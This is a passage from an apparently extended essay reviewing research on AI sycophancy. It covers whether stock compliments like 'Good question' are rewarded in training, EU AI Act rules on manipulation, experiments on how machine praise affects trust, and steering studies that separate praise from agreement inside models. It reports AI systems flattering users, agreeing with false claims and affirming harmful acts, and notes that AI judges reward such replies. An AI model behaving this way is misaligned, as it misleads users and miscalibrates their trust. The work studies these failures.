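The claim that flattery has a purpose in training depends on whether flattering replies get higher ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how well each feature predicted which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best.

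The effect was small. No single feature moved a reply's chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal one more than about six percentage points from 50%. People also favoured truthful replies. When Sharma and colleagues selected replies more strongly for high scores from a model of such preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. A slight bias in the ratings therefore doesn't always grow during training.

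That study was mainly about agreement. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the praise formula, because its example of a sycophantic reply compliments the user on an "insightful question". It used 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote the answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in how sycophantic they were. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

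People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, as they would if they had no preference. Three commercial AI models that judged such pairs chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested four reward models, which score replies during training. These chose sycophantic replies about as often as people did, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41 per cent of pairs. Random choices would have disagreed on about half, so the reward models had learned rather little about which of these replies people like.

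This is evidence against the first premise of the manipulation argument, that the phrase pleases users. It also suggests another way for compliments to spread, because developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters. An assistant trained this way could learn to compliment users because AI judges rate compliments highly, even if users don't care about them. The compliment's function would then be to raise the judge's rating, so it would be odd to say it was there to manipulate users. However, the experiment was small, and its sycophantic replies mixed praise with agreement, so the judges may have been responding to either.

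*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, scored how far replies in three large collections of human preferences validated the user's claims. When one reply was more validating than the other, people preferred it about 59 per cent of the time in two of the collections and 52 per cent in the third. Much of this preference is harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right.

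The collections differed most on invalid claims. When users made such claims about moral or personal matters, people voting on Chatbot Arena, a public website, preferred the more validating reply by 23 percentage points. In Community Alignment, which gathered judgments in five countries to study differences in values, people slightly preferred the less validating reply. What a model learns from ratings therefore depends partly on whom its developers ask and how.

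In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model using an AI judge whose instructions stressed them. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play those values down. The effect is modest, but it shows how a developer who wants a supportive assistant could unintentionally get one that agrees indiscriminately.

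None of these results measures the reward for "Good question" on its own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored only conversations in which the user claimed something, so they would have excluded simple questions such as what the capital of Australia is. There is fairly good evidence that ratings sometimes reward agreement, but the evidence that they reward stock compliments is much weaker, and the best of it points to AI judges more than to people.

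### The European Union's ban

A compliment can be manipulative by a philosopher's definition and still be legal under the European Union's AI Act, which has much stricter criteria. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to one they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Exchange A involves no decision to distort, and the compliment in B does no harm. A customer in D might buy a plan they don't need, but the price of a subscription is rarely a significant harm, and under the Act's preamble, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Only C comes close to being prohibited, since losing one's savings is a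 significant harm. According to *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discusses the word "purposefully" in the draft law, a system can act with intent without reasoning as a person does, if its behaviour forms a systematic pattern aimed at an outcome. Even if a court accepted that, someone would still have to show that the compliment changed the user's decision, and the user was already thinking of buying the share.

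## How machine praise affects trust

Critics who call "Good question" manipulative assume that the compliment pleases users and that pleased users trust the assistant more. Experiments can show whether a compliment changes what people believe or do, and researchers have studied praise from computers since the 1990s. Their conclusions differ, partly because some measured trust while others measured how much people liked the computer.

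### Liking, trust and calibrated trust

People may like an assistant without relying on its answers, just as a reader can enjoy a horoscope without acting on it. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, define trust, as many researchers do, as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects good intentions or behaviour from another. Trust doesn't require affection either, since a traveller can trust a railway timetable without feeling any.

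Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the assistant is. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 95 per cent of questions about capital cities but only 60 per cent of questions about tax. A user who is 80 per cent confident in every answer trusts it too little about capitals and too much about tax. If compliments raise that confidence to 85 per cent for every answer, the user's trust becomes better calibrated for capitals and worse calibrated for tax.

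Praise that increases trust could help a user who distrusts everything an assistant says. But if praise comes before every answer, users can't use it to judge which answers to doubt, and they need to know that to calibrate their trust.

Factory workers learn how far to trust a machine through training and by watching it work. Chatbot users rarely get such training, and Gulati and Oliver argue that they rely on fluency, friendliness and convenience instead. One reason is the halo effect, people's tendency to assume that somebody with one good quality has others too. If so, a user who finds the reply "Great question! Canberra" polite may be slightly more willing to believe that Canberra is Australia's capital. This is plausible, but Gulati and Oliver's essay reports no experiment of its own.

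### Computers as social actors

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, ran the best-known early experiment on machine praise, with 41 people. Miura and Nittono later adapted it, and they describe the original task in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*. A person thought of an animal, and a computer tried to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. If it guessed wrong, the person typed in a new question to help it do better, and the computer commented on that question. So Fogg and Nass were studying what happens when a computer compliments people on their questions nearly 30 years before OpenAI announced "Good question".

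Fogg and Nass had a computer compliment two groups of people. They told one group that the computer had grounds for its praise and the other that it had none. A third group received only generic comments. Although people in the second group knew that the compliments meant nothing, they reported a better mood, better performance and a higher opinion of the computer than the third group did. They responded much like the first group.

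Sincerity may still make a difference. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of roughly one standard deviation, which is large for research of this kind. The outcomes it measured were also closer to liking than to trust, since someone can think well of a computer and still check its answers.

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves explained such results with the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, that people automatically treat computers by the rules they use with each other, even though they know computers aren't people. To test it, they took findings from social psychology, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held. In one study, a computer taught people some facts and then asked how well it had taught them. People who answered on that computer rated it more kindly than those who answered on paper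 or on a second computer, just as people judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks than when someone else does.

*The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004) reviews two objections to the claim that people respond socially to computers. Some critics said that only people who didn't understand computers would do this, but the participants were experienced users. Others said that people were responding to the programmer. Participants denied thinking about the programmer, and they treated two computers as separate individuals even when they believed that one person had programmed both. These results suggest that users don't usually experience an assistant's courtesy as coming from the company that made it, though it may.

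Tests of the hypothesis with children have had mixed results. In 2000, Cheryl Campanella Bracken found that children aged eight to ten liked a computer more when it praised them, felt more capable and remembered more of a story they had read. Chiasson then tested praise, politeness and teamwork for a master's thesis and found little evidence that any of them affected children as the hypothesis predicted. The children were positive about the computer whatever it did. According to Chiasson, there may be no effect, the effect may be too small to find in a study of this size, or problems in the study may have hidden it. If children already rate a computer highly when it doesn't praise them, praise can't raise their ratings much.

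Miura and Nittono ran their own version of the guessing game with 50 Japanese students. Flattering messages made the students calmer but didn't make them like the computer more. They rated its friendliness at 4.61 out of 7 when it flattered them and 4.58 when it made no comments.

Their other experiment came closer to measuring trust, because 72 students had to decide whether to take the computer's advice. Each answered 25 quiz questions with two options. On seven of them, the computer suggested that the other option was right and let the student answer again. Students changed their answer 1.2 times on average if the computer had been flattering them and 2.1 times if it had made no comments. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that flattery makes people more likely to follow advice. Some students found the messages hard to believe or annoying, and Miura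 and Nittono suspect that these students took them as sarcasm.

They also describe a 2008 experiment by Lee in which flattery made a computer character seem more trustworthy but didn't make people more willing to take its suggestions. Measuring trust with a questionnaire can therefore lead to a different conclusion than counting how often people accept advice, even within one experiment.

### Flattery that people see through

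Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied reactions to flattery using a department store's leaflet that praised its readers' fashion sense. According to HKUST (2010), people who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the store's sincerity much more favourably than people who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta concluded that flattery produces a quick favourable reaction that people correct, but do not erase, when they stop to think.

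In another experiment, people chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. The flattering store's coupon was chosen by 54 per cent of those who decided immediately and 80 per cent of those who decided three days later, presumably because they forgot their objections to the leaflet sooner than the pleasant feeling it gave them. People's quick reaction to the store also stayed favourable after they learned bad news about it, such as high prices, although their considered opinion fell.

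Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* adds that people's quick reactions predicted their stated plans to shop there better than their considered opinions did. It also reports that flattery worked better on people who had just written about a trait they wanted to change, and less well on those who had written about a trait they valued. The anxious investor in exchange C may therefore be easier to flatter than someone who asks for the capital of Australia.

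These studies were about shopping, and at least one was small, with 55 students according to HKUST. Choosing a coupon is also very different from believing an answer. The result applies most directly to exchange D, where the compliment leads into a sales offer. A customer who sees through the compliment and declines the offer might still return to the shop a few days later with a slightly better opinion of it.

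Customers may also be less likely to suspect a machine's motives. *Machine talk* (Chai, Li and Huang, 2026) compared flattery and praise from service robots and human staff in five studies. Consumers were more receptive to flattery from robots, but preferred praise from people. They thought people flattered them out of selfishness and praised them out of kindness, but they inferred no motive when a robot did either. Giving the robot a human appearance didn't change this. When Chai and colleagues drew attention to the robot's thought processes, however, consumers saw more of a motive and their preference for praise over flattery grew.

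A shop's robot probably has no motives of its own, but the shop wants to sell things. Customers who excuse the robot's flattery because it has no motive may overlook the motive of whoever programmed it. Gulati and Oliver therefore recommend thinking of chatbots as skilled salespeople whose goals the company sets. This is good advice for exchange D, but it seems too suspicious a view of chatbots in general, since companies also profit from correct answers.

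Many assistants now show some of their reasoning before they answer. If the finding about thought processes applies to chat assistants as well as shop robots, showing this reasoning could make users warier of empty compliments.

### Praise combined with agreement

People may react differently to praise from an assistant that also agrees with them. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement separately. They had 224 people in the United States discuss driverless cars with an assistant built on GPT-4o. In an earlier sample, 45 per cent of people favoured such cars and 40 per cent opposed them, so the assistant would have users on both sides to agree with.

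Each participant talked to one of four assistants, typically for about six minutes. Each assistant had either a complimentary or a neutral tone, and either adapted its stance to the user's or kept it. The complimentary assistants were instructed to be warm and give praise, with examples such as "That's an excellent point!", while the neutral ones were instructed to be professional and avoid praise and emotion. All four began with a balanced overview. The adaptive assistants then argued for whatever the user thought, while the consistent ones continued to present both sides.

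Praise increased social presence, a user's sense of being in contact with somebody and not with a tool. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave the complimentary assistant 4.10 and the neutral one 3.56. Those who felt more social presence also tended to trust the assistant more. Sun and Wang combined these two findings into an indirect effect:

effect of praise on trust through social presence = a × b

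Here a is how much praise raised social presence, and b is how much trust rose with each point of social presence. The indirect effect on trust in the assistant's competence was 0.16. Since a was 0.54, b must have been about 0.3. The indirect effect on emotional trust, such as expecting the assistant to respond caringly, was larger, at 0.27.

The evidence that praise affects social presence is stronger than the evidence that social presence affects trust. People were randomly assigned to receive praise, so the difference in social presence is probably an effect of the assistant's tone. But nobody was assigned to feel more social presence, and people who liked the assistant for other reasons may have rated it highly on both presence and trust. Sun and Wang also report only the effect of praise on trust through social presence, not whether people trusted the complimentary assistant more overall,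 and praise could raise trust in one way while lowering it in another.

The results for authenticity suggest how praise might lower trust. People rated how much they agreed with statements about the assistant, such as that it was pretending in order to please its users. Higher scores in the table mean the assistant seemed more authentic.

| | Adapts to the user's view | Keeps a balanced view |
|---|---|---|
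| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

People found an assistant that paid compliments more authentic when it kept its balanced view, but found one with a neutral tone more authentic when it adopted their view. Averaged over the two tones, authenticity ratings were almost the same whether the assistant adapted (3.82) or not (3.87). An assistant that seemed less authentic also tended to earn less trust, though these effects were small.

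Compliments seem to have made some people distrust the assistant's agreement. Of the people who received both, 26 expressed scepticism in written comments, and one compared the assistant to a "yes man". By contrast, a man whose assistant agreed with him in a neutral tone took this as a sign of his own ability: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". But the assistant was following instructions to support whatever view he expressed.

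This result complicates the argument that praise harms calibrated trust. Heavy compliments gave people a clue that the assistant was trying to please them, which they didn't get from an assistant that agreed without compliments. In an exploratory comparison, 72.9 per cent of people who talked to the neutral, adaptive assistant kept or strengthened their original view, the highest share of the four groups. Sun and Wang caution against reading much into this, since attitudes didn't change significantly overall.

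The two tones may also have differed less than intended. Participants rated how warm, encouraging and complimentary the assistant was, giving the complimentary version an average of 4.97 out of 7 and the neutral version 4.81. The paper calls this 0.16 gap statistically significant. But each average has a standard error of 0.11, which gives the gap a standard error of about 0.16, so it would not normally be significant. One of these figures is probably a misprint. In an earlier test of the same instructions, the gap was 0.70.

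The tones differed in more than praise. Sun and Wang acknowledge that the neutral assistant was also more formal, so some of the effect may come from informality. The complimentary assistant's example phrases included "You're absolutely right!", which expresses agreement, so even the version that kept a balanced view had instructions to sound as if it agreed.

The praise was far heavier than a single "Good question". In a sample conversation, a user says that carmakers should just make ordinary cars safer, and the assistant replies "That's such a brilliant perspective!" It praises the user in nearly every reply. Sun and Wang made the contrast strong so that people would notice it. A single stock opener might create much less social presence and arouse much less suspicion.

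### When users stop believing

Sycophancy can also reduce users' trust in an assistant. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They wrote down a guess, consulted an assistant and then gave a final answer. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with their guesses. They had to consult the assistant for the first question but not for the other two. People with the standard version consulted it and followed its answer 94 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for people with the agreeable version.

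Users were right to trust the assistant less. An assistant that repeats your guess gives you no information about when Napoleon died, so even 58 per cent was too high. The loss of trust protected users, but it would have sounded like a harm to them if Carro had reported only that sycophancy "damages trust".

Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among people using the agreeable version, trust measured by questionnaire fell significantly only for those who saw the answers. Sixteen of those who didn't see them followed the agreeable version throughout, yet 15 of the 16 described its responses as unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve blamed its habit of agreeing with them. People can evidently follow an assistant's answers without trusting them, perhaps because they have no better source.

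The assistant's agreement was highly exaggerated, and Carro acknowledges that the study could not separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its substance. The study also excluded 70 people, some because the agreeable version had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. This could happen only in the group using that version, so the exclusions may have made the two groups differ. The result is a warning about obvious sycophantic agreement, but it is weak evidence of how a short compliment before a correct answer affects trust.

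Users describe similar experiences outside the laboratory. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The messages date from July to December 2025, which includes the months after OpenAI added its compliments. Some users complained that praise in opening lines delayed the answer they wanted. One said they had learned to skip the compliments and look for where the content began.

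Others had set traps of the kind Plutarch recommended for flatterers. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately suggested weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported those too. Another noticed that it always told them they were right when they objected, and concluded that its assessments were worthless. A third had gained confidence in a project from ChatGPT's enthusiasm, but lost all of it when they realised that the enthusiasm was routine, and gave up the project.

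The third user's trust was poorly calibrated both before and after discovering that the praise was empty. The praise had made the project look certain to succeed, but its emptiness was not evidence that the project was bad. Flattery can therefore mislead people again once they recognize it, because they may discard sound advice along with the compliments.

Some forum users valued the affirmation, especially if they were isolated or in distress, and one who worked in mental health defended it. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, 9.5 per cent expressed serious concerns, and 1.3 per cent mentioned a loss of trust. They counted these with word lists, which miss a good deal, and found the posts by searching for terms related to sycophancy. The figures therefore describe people who discussed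 the subject, not ChatGPT's users in general.

### An experiment with "Amazing question!"

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closest to testing a praise formula. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the greatest variety of plants after Brazil. A chatbot proposed an answer to each question, and three of the six answers each participant saw were deliberately wrong. Participants could also search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

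Some people saw plainly written answers, and others saw the same answers in a warm version. The warm version always began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further.

When the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm version, enough to raise a 50% chance of agreement to about 67%. If warmth made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answer elsewhere, so skipped checks don't seem to explain the extra agreement.

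Warmth apparently raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much, but this result and the result for all answers together both narrowly missed statistical significance. This pattern is expected if warmth doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. It makes people a little more trusting of all answers, but no better at telling good ones from bad.

Warmth also didn't significantly change how many questions people got right. Each question had four options, so people could agree with more wrong answers without making more mistakes. Some may have exchanged their own wrong answer for the chatbot's. Yazan and colleagues describe warmth as a critical influence on overreliance, which seems strong for one significant result out of several.

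Like Sun and Wang, they found that people didn't consider the neutral chatbot cold. It scored 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. Both experiments therefore compared a friendly assistant with a very friendly one. They don't show how praise would affect trust in an assistant as curt as some users found the first version of GPT-5.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears when each outcome is considered separately. Fogg and Nass found that flattery improved people's mood and their opinion of the computer. Miura and Nittono also found that it relaxed people, but it didn't make them follow the computer's suggestions. These results are compatible, because a compliment can make a conversation more pleasant without making an answer more believable. The two studies do conflict over whether flattery makes people like the computer more. The small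 samples, the wording of the messages and the differences between American and Japanese customs could all be responsible.

The effect of praise also depends on what accompanies it. In Sun and Wang's experiment, praise made an assistant seem more authentic than a neutral tone did when the assistant kept a balanced view, but less authentic when it changed sides. Researchers who tested only one of these behaviors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether praise makes an assistant more believable, depending on which one they chose.

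Timing could matter as much. Chan and Sengupta found little sign that flattery influenced people when they chose a coupon immediately, but a strong influence when they chose three days later. Carro's participants spent less than half an hour on the task, and Sun and Wang's conversations were even shorter, so neither experiment could show what happens to someone who reads "Good question" several times a day for a year. They might stop noticing the phrase, come to resent it, or grow fond of the assistant without knowing why.

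People also need to find out when an assistant is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which assistants with good and bad records disagreed with people. When people received feedback, talking with an assistant that had been helpful changed their confidence by about 37 percentage points more than talking with one that had not. Without feedback, a good record made no difference.

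Carro's participants who saw the correct answers could judge the assistant by its record, but many users of real assistants can't. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia can check the answer in a moment, while the worried investor in exchange C may not learn for years whether the advice was sound, and even then luck will make it hard to tell. An assistant's manner probably affects trust more when people have no record to go by, although the experiments on feedback didn't vary praise.

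### The missing test

No published experiment seems to have tested whether adding an opener such as "Good question" to an otherwise identical answer makes people trust an assistant more.

Such an experiment would be simple to design. People would see the same mixture of right and wrong answers, with or without "good question" in front, and researchers would count how often they accepted each kind. If the phrase made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones, their trust would be better calibrated. If it made them accept more of both equally, as warmth seems to have done in the study by Yazan and colleagues, it would only make them more credulous.

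It would need to be large, because the effect of two words is probably small. Suppose that people accept 50 per cent of wrong answers without the phrase and 53 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, researchers would need about this many judgments of wrong answers in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 0.03² ≈ 4,350

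Yazan and colleagues had 597 such judgments. An effect of three percentage points would be hard for a university laboratory to detect, but it would matter in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. The product's maker could quickly collect enough judgments to detect it.

A third group could see "Good question" only before questions that independent judges had rated highly. Comparing this group with the one that always saw the phrase would show whether people notice when an assistant praises selectively, and whether they then trust both its compliments and its answers more.

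## Whether the harm comes from praise or from agreement

A defender of "Good question" can accept that sycophantic assistants do harm but argue that the harm comes from telling people they are right when they are wrong. On this view, an assistant that says "Good question" and then corrects a user's mistake serves them better than one that confirms the mistake without praise, so companies should reduce false agreement and leave the compliments alone.

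This defence depends on two testable claims. One is that agreement changes what people believe and do, while a friendly manner makes little difference. The other is that a company can make an assistant compliment users without also making it agree with them more.

### Advice about quarrels

The best-known evidence for the first claim is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*. It is about affirmation, which is broader than agreement with a claim. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you", the assistant contradicts the user's claim while affirming the user.

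Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models affirm what users have done or plan to do. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives the same figure.

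The 49 is a gap in percentage points, though most readers would take it as a relative increase. A table in an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), shows that people endorsed the user's action in 39 per cent of their replies to requests for advice. The models' rates ran from 77 to 94 per cent and averaged 87. That is a gap of about 48 points, but it means the models endorsed users more than twice as often. A relative figure can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate was zero by design. The 49 seems to be the average of the gaps for the three sets of messages, which were 48, 51 and 47 points.

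These rates leave out the replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. Across all replies in the same table, GPT-4o openly endorsed the user's action 19 per cent of the time and people did so 12 per cent of the time. The gap in objections was larger, with people objecting in 19 per cent of replies and GPT-4o in 2 per cent. GPT-4o's main fault here was that it rarely criticised the user, and removing compliments would not fix that.

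Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, people imagined they were in a quarrel taken from the Reddit forum. In one quarrel, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife has had a miscarriage. Each person read an AI reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third experiment, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the reply affirmed them.

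| | Imagined quarrel, style also varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, supposed source also varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

People also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an affirming one.

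The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of each difference may come from criticism making people humbler. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

In the experiment that varied style, half of the replies were plain and half were written like a close friend's, with phrases such as "Hey there". The friendly style made no significant difference to whether people thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship. When the reply was critical, it raised people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.15 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.16 to 0.47). Even the top of that range is less than a quarter of the effect of taking the person's side.

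Affirmation also increased people's trust in the assistant by 6 to 9 per cent. The effect of style on trust depended on what the assistant said. In the earlier version of the paper, the friendly style raised moral trust, meaning belief in the assistant's honesty and goodwill, by 0.41 points when the reply was critical. When the reply was affirming, the effect was 0.63 points lower:

0.41 − 0.63 = −0.22

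So friendliness made a critic seem more honest but did not do the same for a flatterer. Compliments had a similar effect in Sun and Wang's experiment on driverless cars. The *Science* version reports only the interaction as significant and puts it at −0.57 instead of −0.63, so its exact size is uncertain.

These results support the defence, but a friendly style is not the same as praise. The affirming replies contained praise in both styles. The plain one told the husband that he had been "thoughtful", and the friendly one said that his behaviour showed "a lot of empathy". The critical replies told him that he had been inconsiderate or insensitive. The experiment shows that friendly wording such as "Hey there" makes little difference to people's judgment of a quarrel, but it can't show that praise makes no difference, because people received either both praise and support or neither.

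### Praise and agreement inside a model

The defence's second claim is about whether the assistant's praise and agreement come from the same mechanism. If one mechanism produced both, a company that made its assistant more complimentary would also make it agree more. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, by some of the researchers who later devised SYPR, tests this by looking inside several models.

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers, each of which revises them. The researchers prepared answers to simple sums and factual questions. In some the user's claim was true and in others false, and some answers included a compliment, such as "That was such an insightful question". The researchers recorded the numbers inside the model for each answer. For each behaviour, they then took the average for answers that showed it and subtracted the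 average for answers that didn't:

w = average with the behaviour − average without it

The result, w, is a direction in the model's internal space. If it captures the behaviour, adding some of it while the model is working should produce more of that behaviour, and subtracting it should produce less:

new state = old state + α × w

Here α sets how hard the researchers push. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the main model, Qwen3 30B, the similarity between agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones started at about 0.99 and fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

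Pushing along one direction mostly changed only that behaviour. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push towards praise: change in praise | 9.3 | 3.9 | 38.8 |
| Same push: largest change in agreement | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.9 |
| Push towards false agreement: change in false agreement | 16.6 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
| Same push: largest change in anything else | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

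In the two Qwen models, changing praise hardly affected agreement. In Llama, agreement changed by about a fifth as much as praise, so the two are less separate there.

This is strong evidence that praise and agreement can be separated, and the sample compliment is very close to "Good question". It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers added compliments to true and false answers alike, which made praise and agreement unrelated in the examples used to calculate the directions. They also tested more natural conversations, where changing agreement left praise unchanged, but those tests were designed to detect agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no natural test of praise.

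Praise and agreement may also have different causes. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that models often accept a user's false claim because they give too much weight to information in the conversation, not because they seek approval. In their experiments, models also followed false claims from other sources, and followed those from seemingly reliable sources more often than the user's own. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, made little difference.

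If that is right, some ways of reducing agreement will make an assistant stubborn. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and a credible source's only 27 per cent of the time, although half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Sonnet 5's rates were 78 and 98 per cent. Shapira and colleagues did not study praise, and their explanation doesn't extend easily to it. A user who asks for the capital of Australia has made no claim for the assistant to overweight, so "Great question!" must have another cause.

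### Why training for warmth can still increase agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, seem to contradict this separation. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on these replies and tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

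The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." It was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. (The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four sets of questions range from about 5 to 9.) Except for the smallest, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

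Both results can be true, because praise and agreement can have separate directions inside a model and still increase together if training encourages both. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* shows that researchers can increase a model's praise without increasing its agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to copy a whole manner, including expressions of empathy, informal language and validating phrases. They suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns the manner may also learn the avoidance.

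It is less certain that warmth itself did the damage. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth was the cause. But *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports controls that used the same training data with and without warm rewriting, and attributes much of the loss to distribution shift, meaning that the conversations differed from the models' earlier training data. Both findings could hold if cold rewriting improves accuracy enough to hide the damage the conversations do. One of the three cold models did become slightly more accurate than its original.

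Warmth can also do some harm. In the same paper, reinforcement learning aimed at empathy made models more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and at being honest about beliefs. The researchers conclude that whether warmth helps or harms depends on the model, the task and the method.

Making a model agree less can also make it less likely to validate users who deserve it. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on conversations in which users either did or did not deserve validation. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven also failed significantly more often to validate users who deserved it. Most had rarely failed in this way without the instruction. In a smaller test, even an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth had this side effect in two of four models.

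The defence's second claim therefore needs qualifying. A company can probably add compliments without adding agreement, but it can't assume it has. None of these studies trained a model to say "Good question" and changed nothing else. If a company did that, the useful test would be to ask the old and new versions for the capital of Australia while suggesting that it is Sydney, and compare how often each agrees.

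### What affirmation does to people's view of themselves

Even if praise doesn't change the facts in an answer, it might make people overestimate themselves. News reports that chatbots have this effect are based mainly on *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and certain. They also made people more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

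The chatbots mostly affirmed political opinions. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, explains that the researchers told some chatbots to validate the person's perspective and others to question it, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. Hearing one's politics confirmed is very different from hearing "Good question". It might flatter people's intelligence without any compliment, since people who hear only evidence for their own view can easily conclude that they were clever to hold it.

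The last of the three experiments is more useful for judging the phrase, because it separated facts from validation. Some chatbots gave people facts that supported or opposed their view, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's attitudes, and validation accounted for most of their enjoyment. This supports the defence fairly directly, since the part people enjoyed wasn't the main thing that changed their minds. But enjoyment also brings people back, and the next conversation may contain one-sided facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to agree if someone asks whether films are getting longer, and just as likely to agree if they ask whether films are getting shorter.

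Another experiment casts doubt on the effect on self-image. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal decisions with a sycophantic assistant did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person afterwards than those who used a neutral one. They showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above particular people in their lives, but this could be due to chance. The inflated self-image that Rathje and colleagues found may fade within days or depend on talking about politics.

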